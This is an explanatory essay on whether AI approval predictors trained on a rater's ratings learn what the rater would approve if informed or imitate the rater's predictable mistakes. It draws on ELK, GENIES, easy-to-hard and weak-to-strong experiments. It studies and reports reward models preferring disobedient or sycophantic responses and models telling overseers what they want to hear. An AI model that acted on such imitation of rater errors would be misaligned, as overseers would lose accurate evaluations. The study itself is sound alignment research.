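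Christiano makes a related argument in *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital. He asks the reader to imagine having to earn the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible strategy is to watch the aliens, infer what they value, and help them get it. This takes very little data about approval itself, just enough to confirm a few hypotheses such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes", because the rest can be learned from the aliens' behavior. A predictor that learned about people this way could work out that Hugh wants his customer records intact without seeing many of his ratings.

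Hugh's ratings of changes he can judge fit the hypothesis that he approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that he approves of actions that *appear* to. Evidence from outside the ratings seems to favor the second. Human writing is full of people who approved of something and later regretted it, which suggests that Hugh will approve the corrupting change. But a model that has learned this about people has also learned what he would say afterwards, so it could output either his initial rating or the one he would give later.

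Christiano's main argument for expecting imitation is that a system whose task already requires it to predict people can predict their answers with little extra machinery. Answering honestly may require new machinery to translate the system's internal representations into ordinary language.

That translation gets more complex as the model's concepts get further from people's. In the vault example, a person might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the model represents what is at each point in space. The translation is then a short search through the points. If the model represents atoms, or the fields that physicists use to describe them, translation takes more steps. The length of the human simulator depends only on how complicated people's picture of the world is, so if the gap is large enough, the simulator is shorter than the translator.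 Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't realistic, but they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing neural networks.

Penalizing computation as well as length makes training more likely to favor the translator. The translator can reuse what the forecasting model has already computed, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning for each question. This advantage might grow as models get larger, but it disappears if the training cases need only easy reasoning, because the simulator then needs little computation too. Christiano and his co-authors still saw more hope here than in their other attempts to favor the translator, since a dataset with hard enough cases might make the simulator need more computation than the translator.

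The translation argument looks weak for the software change. "Misreads the old date format" is an ordinary phrase in the human writing that language models learn from. Predicting a reviewer's reaction is probably just as easy for such a model, so simplicity doesn't clearly settle how the predictor extrapolates. The argument is stronger where a model relies on patterns that people have no words for.

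### Are rough models of people good enough?

Christiano's post on act-based agents, also on Arbital, is more optimistic. These agents, which include approval-directed agents, choose each action according to the user's short-term preferences. Christiano argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they won't approve of being killed. In Christiano's picture, a large range of interpretations of human preferences around the right one are "good enough". An agent that starts with any of them will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which eventually leads it to the right interpretation.

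In the comments, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A model of the user might generalize that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but use a version of utility that differs from theirs. It might then predict approval for something irreversible, such as killing the users, because that action scores highest on its version.

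Christiano replied, "I'm not impressed by this objection." He said the prediction would be objectively bad, and that it looks "comically bad" to a person. He thought the question was how hard it would be for a model to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that the flaw might seem so obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans, but he still thought it easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that kill them.

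In another exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates the opposite view with ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI system can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, and the system predicts "red" again. This is a glaring error to the person, but it was a reasonable prediction given the data.

Christiano's point is persuasive for actions like the one he chose. Anyone who understands that a plan will kill Hugh knows how he would rate it, and his informed and reported approval agree. If the plan's description hides its lethal effect, the two differ, and a predictor that perfectly forecasts Hugh's rating would output a high score. A predictor could know people well enough to land in the crater and still output either rating. Yudkowsky's barrels are closer to this problem, although he meant their contents to stand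 for open questions about human values rather than facts hidden from a rater.

In another discussion on Arbital, Christiano proposed treating this as an empirical question about what learning systems find hard. Yudkowsky worried that the evidence might not arrive in time. A small model might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems were of the same kind as its training problems, and the test would then miss the part of the assumption that matters most. Hugh's held-back ratings have this weakness because they are of the same kind as the ratings used for training.

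### Predictable mistakes in the ratings

Limiting the training data to actions Hugh can judge is hard in practice. Someone has to decide which changes qualify, and a change whose flaw Hugh missed looks to him like one he judged well. Some of his mistaken ratings will therefore end up in the training data.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that human raters' errors favor imitation. Raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. In the odds formula, each predictable error adds a negative term to the sum, because the imitating rule predicts the mistaken rating and the informed rule doesn't. If the errors have a compact description, the imitating rule is also shorter, which raises its prior probability. Random errors have neither effect, because neither rule predicts them.

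*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) says one wrong label is enough to rule out "tell the truth", because that rule no longer fits every example, while "tell the questioner what they believe" still does. That follows if a rule has to fit every label exactly. If the learning method allows for noise, a single wrong label can count as a slip and add only a modest penalty to the informed rule. A mistake that recurs whenever a change mishandles old records is harder to dismiss, because the penalty grows with every example.

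Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in this case, every system that performs optimally reproduces the evaluator's verdicts if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a network may never learn a mistake that is rare or hard to describe. The theorem identifies the behavior that training rewards, but experiments are needed to measure how closely real models approach it.

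Yudkowsky adds that training corrects mistaken beliefs and mistaken goals differently. A false belief about the world leads a model to make wrong predictions, which training penalizes, but a rule for scoring actions that goes wrong only outside the training cases produces no errors for training to penalize. People still disagree about what to infer from models that behave well. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that a preference the post attributes to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, may not reflect a robust concern with events in the world.

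### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learning method cannot work out what a person values from their behavior alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. So a method that has only Hugh's ratings cannot work out which of them are mistakes and recover what he really values.

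A person can be modeled as a reward function *V*, which captures what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns values into behavior and contains all the person's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot infer *V* and *p* without further assumptions. Any values are compatible with that behavior, because some planner produces it whatever the values are.

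The usual remedy is to prefer the shortest explanation, but several absurd explanations are very short:

- The person values nothing, and the planner simply produces the observed behavior.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always picks the best action by that standard.
- The person values *not* doing what they do, and always picks the worst action by that standard.

A short program can construct each of these from the behavior itself, so they are close to the minimum possible length. The sensible explanation also has an opposite. For any planner *p*, define a reversed planner by

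$$\bar p(V)=p(-V), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \bar p(-V)=p(V)$$

Reversing both the planner and the values leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. We therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring short explanations.

Hugh's rating of 8 for the corrupting change raises the same difficulty. He may think corruption has a one-in-eight chance and would rate the change 1 if he saw the corruption. He may think it has an even chance and would rate the change 7, since ½ × 9 + ½ × 7 = 8. Or he may know that the change will corrupt the records and still rate it 8. His informed approval in these three cases is 1, 7 and 8. The imitating rule doesn't depend on which explanation is correct, because all three predict a rating of 8.

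The result depends on the programming language, since that determines the length of each explanation, and one can invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a reasonable language, in which operations like reversing a planner take little code. They also argue but do not prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the exact size of many human biases, and people disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as rational. A result about shortest programs also does not establish what a neural network will learn.

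Armstrong and Mindermann see a solution in *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's values or planner that no observation can establish. A common one is that people usually choose what is better for them and make only random errors. The Bradley–Terry formula builds this in, so it treats systematic mistakes as preferences. A weaker option is to start from that assumption and let the model of the planner adapt to the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

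Selecting judgeable actions also requires a normative assumption that Hugh's ratings of these actions are correct and that he values the same things when he sees less. Given this, his ratings with the old record in view show that he would rate a corrupting change 1, which rules out the explanations in which he would rate it 7 or 8. The developers now know how to interpret his mistaken rating. But the training objective still only rewards matching the ratings in the data, and the imitating rule matches them just as well.

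### Rules that track neither kind of approval

The odds formula compares only two rules, and both could be unlikely. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the human simulator is just one of many ways of reasoning that answer every question people can answer. Others do so without resembling human reasoning or drawing on the forecasting model. These might do better than people in some areas, but probably not by much.

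The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter whose answers would follow neither the truth nor what a person would conclude. One idea for penalizing the human simulator was to reward reporters whose answers vary when the forecasting model's internal state changes but the footage doesn't. A reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the footage, and answering as if it were the real one.

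A predictor can also learn a much cruder rule. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical attempt to correct a language model that repeats superstitions about broken mirrors and cracks in the pavement. In every example, the right answer is that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The model might learn to say this about everything, including sticking a fork in an electrical socket.

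The predictor for Hugh's software might learn to check the old record if the input contains one, and otherwise to score how tidy the code is. This rule fits all the training ratings. It might give a clumsy but safe change 3 and the corrupting change 9.5, which is higher than Hugh would rate it whether or not he was informed. The rule could be shorter than both the informed and the imitating rule, because it doesn't require understanding what the code does or what Hugh would conclude from it. The reward models that favored jargon may have learned something similar.

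More varied ratings of actions Hugh can judge can eliminate many of these rules. If he also rates changes simple enough to judge without an old record, he will give low ratings to tidy ones that plainly do nothing useful, and scoring by tidiness will no longer fit the ratings. But the ratings can't eliminate a rule that makes mistakes only on changes he can't judge.

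## Experiments with correct ratings on easy cases only

Correct ratings of easy cases don't determine how a predictor will score hard ones, but an experiment can show how it scores them if someone other than the rater knows the right answers.

### Christiano's translation test

Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. His example is a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its trainers read only English. They can check its answers about French grammar in a textbook and its definitions in a dictionary, but they can't tell whether it is right about a speaker's tone. They train it on questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. Bilingual people grade those answers.

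The model already uses tone to predict the next word of a French sentence. If it answers badly, it's probably because training didn't teach it to report that information. Similarly, in the software example, one predictor might be unable to work out what a change does to old records, while another might work it out but score the change on something else.

Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone wouldn't be enough. He was more hopeful about also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. They can also check whether the model describes the same phrase consistently in different contexts. Models that pass these checks give answers that are either true or convincingly made up. Since the model must give true answers about grammar and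 definitions, giving true answers about everything might be the easiest behavior to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. Hugh could use similar checks, for example by rejecting a predictor whose score for a change depends on variable names.

He wanted to use only three to five categories of question, because he thought the real problem involves a few large jumps. People answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis would catch, and they never get some questions right.

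His main worry was that the test might be too easy, because text used to train language models contains many honest explanations of French and little convincing nonsense about it. A model could do well for that reason and still fail on subjects that nobody understands. He also suggested trying a model that plays Go or StarCraft and has never read anything about the game.

Christiano didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to adopt the instrumental policy of telling people what they want to hear. He expected more mundane failures to appear first.

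### Reward models under 69 shifts

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models and found many mundane failures. They built 69 *distribution shifts*, each of which pairs a training set with a test set of a different kind. A reward model sees an instruction and two responses and must pick the response that follows the instruction better, so random guessing would score 50%. Their main model was Meta's LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned on about 650 examples at a time. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels.

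They compared the results with a rule that uses no ratings. It picks the response that the original language model finds more predictable, as measured by

$$L(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the instruction, *y* is the response, and |*y*| is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The *extreme* shifts change the task a great deal but aren't designed to cause a particular mistake. After training on Python problems, the model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Clymer and colleagues also trained it on easy Raven's matrices, puzzles that require finding the pattern in a grid of shapes to complete it, and it scored 75% on much harder ones. They call this figure accuracy in one place and a share of the accuracy the model could reach with training on the hard puzzles in another. When trained on easy programming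 problems and tested on hard ones, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the predictability rule, and none of four other training methods beat the rule either.

The *probing* shifts separate following instructions from things that usually accompany it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, but the prompt also says that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues report that a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt included such rewards. The table shows results for this and other probing tests. The last column gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy after training on the test task itself or on a version without misleading cues.

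| Training data | Test | Fine-tuned model | Predictability rule | Trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Obeying despite a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Python | Avoiding common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Python | Giving a wrong answer on request | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Raven's matrices | Avoiding a typical human reasoning mistake | 13% | 37% | 100% |
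| Raven's matrices | Avoiding one kind of sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The last column shows that LLaMA-30B could make these distinctions. On the reward test, 46% is close to chance, so the model trained on mathematics did not consistently prefer disobedience, but it did not use obedience as its criterion either. The good result on sycophancy shows that a narrow training set doesn't always lead to failure.

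In another experiment, the better response was always the shorter one in the training data and the longer one in the test data. The fine-tuned model did far worse than chance on the test data. It still favored shorter responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the set in which the longer response was better.

That was unusual. For most of the shifts they tried this on, replacing about six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task completely changed the model's behavior. A few correct ratings of hard actions might therefore help a lot, but Hugh can't provide them for changes he can't judge.

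### A preference for predictable text

Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned model's choice matched the predictability rule's on 70% of test examples and the correct answer on 66%. Some agreement with the rule is expected because both are often right, but two rules that were each right 66% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on only about 55% of examples (0.66² + 0.34²).

In these experiments, the model's extrapolation matches neither informed approval nor the approval raters would report. Anyone who reads the prompt about the barking animal can see which response breaks the instruction, so a rater would prefer the one that follows it, with or without further information. Reported and informed approval therefore agree, and a model that prefers the other response matches neither. The same is true when the instruction asks for a wrong answer and the model prefers the right one.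 The results on misconceptions and reasoning mistakes are more ambiguous, because a fallible person might make the same errors. But the training labels didn't teach those errors, so the model must have learned them from its pretraining text.

It is less clear that the model was using predictability. Its final layer started out random, so it had no built-in preference for likely text. It could have learned one in training, because the better response was the more predictable one in 78% of training examples for the extreme shifts. If so, models should have relied on predictability more when it identified the better response more often in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship. They suggest that a model more readily learns features that are common in ordinary text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, but call their evidence for this weak.

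Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. They also made more of the same mistakes as the predictability rule. The models date from 2023 and had between 3 and 30 billion parameters, so the scores are out of date and the size range is too narrow to show how a current model would do.

Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that read a judgment from the model's internal activity. On 15 particularly hard shifts, the best of these methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it was still close to chance or worse on six of the shifts.

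### Easy training data that was enough

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, got much more encouraging results with models that answer questions rather than rate answers. They gave Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones provide:

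$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{none}}{\text{hard}-\text{none}}$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions after the model has seen examples of that kind. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

In most of Hase and colleagues' tests on science, mathematics and general knowledge, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. When the test questions were college science and mathematics, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade ones 57%. Many of these tests put only about ten examples in the prompt, and the model can't have learned college physics from ten third-grade questions. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples lead a model to use what it already knows, largely regardless of how hard the question is.

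They also simulated labeling mistakes. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. This somewhat supports leaving out Hugh's ratings of changes he can't judge. But the simulation varied only how often labels were wrong, whereas Hugh's mistakes also follow a pattern.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with reward models, which score answers. They used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained the reward models on levels 1 to 3 to judge whether each step of a solution is correct, then applied them to levels 4 and 5. They had another model write many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its reward score. This weighted vote beat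 a simple majority vote, by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A reward model can therefore be useful on problems harder than any in its training data.

The gains were much smaller when Sun and colleagues used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. In another, accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the model solved about seven more in the first set and three more in the second. Rewarding only correct final answers to easy problems, without the reward model, raised accuracy on hard problems to 14.1% and 15.3%, which is most of the combined gain.

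Sun and colleagues judged their reward models mainly by these downstream results, not by how often the models scored a step correctly. A weighted vote can help even if many scores are wrong, since correct solutions agree on an answer while incorrect ones often disagree. Picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than the weighted vote, and the researchers suspected overoptimization was the cause.

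They also ran a test on code, which is closer to Hugh's situation. They trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. With their larger model, this solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single attempt. On competition problems, the figures were 3% and 0%. The task's automatic tests determined whether a program was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would detect a fault that those tests missed.

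The main experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) train models on a weaker model's flawed labels, but an appendix describes training a model only on easy chess puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, it did no better than the same model without that training.

### Hard for people or hard for the model

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because it mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula with the same form as Bradley–Terry:

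$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\sigma(\theta_j-\beta_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and less at more distant ones, where accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without this training.

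The resulting difficulty scores were only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty. Some of the college questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have been easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the earlier tests, but both kinds of difficulty matter for approval predictors, because Hugh has to judge a change and the predictor has to work out what it does. Informed extrapolation is most feasible when the change is hard for Hugh but easy for the model. The favorable results of Hase and colleagues may come mostly from such cases.

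A model may do poorly on questions that are hard for it just because it hasn't worked out the answers, and no choice of ratings can make it report what it hasn't worked out. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on math problems from the two easiest levels improved results at level 3. But even training on levels 1 to 4 brought little improvement at level 5, where the model had started at 3% accuracy. Christiano's translation test avoids this ambiguity because the model demonstrably uses tone.

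### Recent tests of reward models

Reward models that check mathematics have a similar weakness. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes models trained to judge individual steps in solutions to problems from MATH or from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These models do well on fairly simple problems but are less accurate on problems at the level of the AIME, a demanding competition for high school students.

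Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent reward models that score videos of robots at work. They checked how often each model ranked pairs of videos of the same task as human evaluators had. Agreement was 72–77% when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52–62% when it used tools, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate clip, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three models gave the clip high scores.

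A person watching the video can see the collision, so the error comes from the predictor and not the rater. Tian and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of failures in the training data, which leads models to give high scores to signs of progress that usually accompany success. But their study doesn't isolate the effect of easy training data, because the developers hadn't limited training to simple tasks, and one of the three systems was GPT-5 with written instructions and no special training for this purpose. GPT-5's agreement with people improved when it was shown videos of real failures.

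The way a reward model produces its score also matters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs, using the same language models, training data and loss function for both. An *explicit* reward model has an added layer that outputs a number, like the models described earlier. An *implicit* one computes the score from the probability that the language model gives to the response:

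$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant. Training the implicit model to score a response higher makes that exact wording more likely. It may leave the score of a response that says the same thing in other words unchanged, or even lower it.

Razin and colleagues trained both designs on general preference data. The implicit models were usually less accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code. The experiment didn't vary difficulty, but it shows that two predictors trained on identical ratings can extrapolate differently because of a small difference in design.

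### Someone could label the hard cases

All these tests need a correct answer for every hard case, and nearly all of them use cases that some person could have labeled. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for questions that almost no amount of human effort can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems. Clymer and colleagues note that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment.

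Suppose a predictor is trained on a third grader's ratings of answers to simple science questions, and then has to rate answers to college physics questions. It would do badly if it predicted what the third grader would say. It could do well by working out which answers are true, or by predicting what a physicist would say, which it can learn from the many physics texts in its training data. A high score therefore shows that the predictor isn't imitating the third grader, but not whether it would be right where the physicist is wrong.

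For Hugh's software change, imitating an expert would be good enough, because a database engineer could spot the problem with the old dates. Imitation would not help with a fault that every available engineer would miss. Testing whether a predictor can catch such a fault requires labels that don't depend on expert judgment. In Christiano's Go example, playing the game out can show whether a group of stones survives. Clymer and colleagues suggest predicting the next word of a text, which language models already do better than people. The right answer comes from the text, even when every expert would have guessed wrong.

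## Experiments with ratings that contain the rater's mistakes

Suppose Hugh's company trains the predictor on every rating he has given, including his 8s for changes that corrupt old dates. The imitating rule now fits the training data better than the informed rule, so training pushes the predictor toward it. The predictor could still end up closer to informed approval if Hugh's mistakes are harder to learn than the quality he was trying to judge, or if training stops before the predictor has learned them.

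### A small model in the rater's place

Testing this takes ratings with realistic mistakes and a separate source of correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got both by using a small language model as the rater. Their experiments at OpenAI have three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the data. This model is the supervisor, and its answers on the other half are the weak labels.
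2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is accuracy on test questions with known answers. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Its PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A smaller student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58.

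A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen only correct labels has a PGR of 1. But a PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student copied its supervisor, because it could make as many mistakes as the supervisor on different questions.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

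For the reward models, the labels treated as correct are the choices of human raters. The small model stands in for Hugh, and the human raters for an informed Hugh. Even a student with a PGR of 1 would only have learned those raters' reported approval, including their mistakes.

### Half the gap on language tasks, a tenth on reward modeling

Burns and colleagues first tried naive training, in which the student fits the weak labels. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, although the largest student recovered only about a quarter with the smallest supervisor. On chess, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

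On reward modeling, the task closest to predicting approval, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were only somewhat larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues list the reason for these poor results as an open question. They raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the responses in the dataset, without telling it which ones the raters preferred. This perhaps helped by making the differences between responses more prominent in the model's internal activity. Some of the gain may have come from the responses themselves, since people or stronger models may have written them.

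PGR also gives a student credit for what it knew before it saw any labels. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a supervisor model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 52.6% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.4% with no training, 86.0% after training on the supervisor's labels and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By the PGR formula, the student had already recovered 78% of the gap before any training.

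Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. Training on the weak labels raised its score by 6.6 points, compared with the 7.6 points it would have gained from correct labels, although the supervisor got nearly half of the test questions wrong. The student can't have learned many of the answers from such a supervisor. More likely, it mainly learned what kind of answer to give, as Hase and colleagues suggested for easy examples.

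Training on weak labels can also make a model worse. In the chess experiments, some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

### Signs of copying

If a student had unlimited weak labels and fitted them perfectly, it would reproduce the supervisor and its PGR would be zero. Training is short in practice, but Burns and colleagues saw students move towards that outcome. On reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the human labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The student hadn't seen any example twice, so it was learning regularities in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples, rather than memorizing repeated ones.

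Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Using agreement with the weak labels to choose when to stop gave only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

High agreement between student and supervisor is another sign that the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A student that is always right agrees with it on 70%. If a student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the questions, so the student shares at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, for all three kinds of task and all model sizes.

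However, larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising because a larger model can fit more complicated patterns, so it should reproduce any set of labels more easily. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited.

The students' internal activity also contained more accurate information than their outputs. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the internal activity of students fine-tuned on weak labels. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, well above the students' own answers. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on models that had not been fine-tuned, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract.

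### Letting the student disagree

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answer:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the probability the student assigns to "yes", *f*_w(*x*) is the supervisor's probability, and *f̂(x)* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

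The formula is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)*f*_w + α*f̂*. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Naive training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays "yes". If the student's probability is near 0.5, the supervisor's label still influences it early in training, while α is small.

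This *confidence loss* raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student and smallest supervisor. Most of the improvement came from students copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the students' answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the training labels. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive training.

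The method depends on the student's initial answers being mostly right, because it reinforces wrong answers as readily as right ones. It also moves the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits a dataset known to have equal numbers of each answer. But Hugh's company doesn't know what share of Arthur's changes are good.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that students learn

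The supervisors in these experiments made the mistakes that small language models make, but Hugh makes different ones. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same.

Their simplest test used the internal activity of a mid-sized model as it read science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that received only part of this activity. The student was another simple classifier that received all of it, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra part. The student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor substantially more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to give the same error rate. Trained on these labels, the student was far more accurate than they were.

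A third version added random errors to the labels of one easily copied supervisor. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's without those errors. Likewise, a predictor that averaged out a careless Hugh's slips would still predict his approval of changes that corrupt old dates.

Burns and colleagues also altered the labels of the language datasets, again keeping the error rate equal to a real supervisor's. PGR varied widely depending on which labels they flipped. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

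In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR under naive training fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, from about 0.8, although that loss still helped on several tasks. The student was the same model with the same knowledge in both cases, and the only difference was that the supervisor's opinion had become easier to predict.

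The equivalent for a predictor in Hugh's company would be an input that included the reviewer's comments. A remark such as "looks fine to me" would reveal the rating, so training would do little to make the predictor use the code.

### People may be easier to imitate

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people far better than their students imitated small models. The students weren't trained to predict a weaker language model's mistakes, whereas models trained on human writing get a lot of practice predicting what people think and say. The PGRs in the main experiments may therefore be too optimistic. The finding that larger students copy less may also not hold when the raters are human, since a larger model is probably better at predicting people.

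The measured biases in human ratings, such as a preference for agreement or for lists, recur across many raters and can be described briefly. They are therefore more like errors on the longest questions than like random errors.

As in the easy-to-hard tests, a student could also outperform a small supervisor by drawing on human answers in its training text. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this possibility, because its students had never seen labeled images before the experiment and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But the students had learned from the pictures themselves, and the categories were ordinary ones that anyone would recognize.

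### When students inherit errors

Later theoretical work tries to identify which of a supervisor's mistakes a student will keep. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for why students outperform their supervisors: the student can represent more, its training penalizes complexity more heavily, or training stops before it learns the supervisor's errors.

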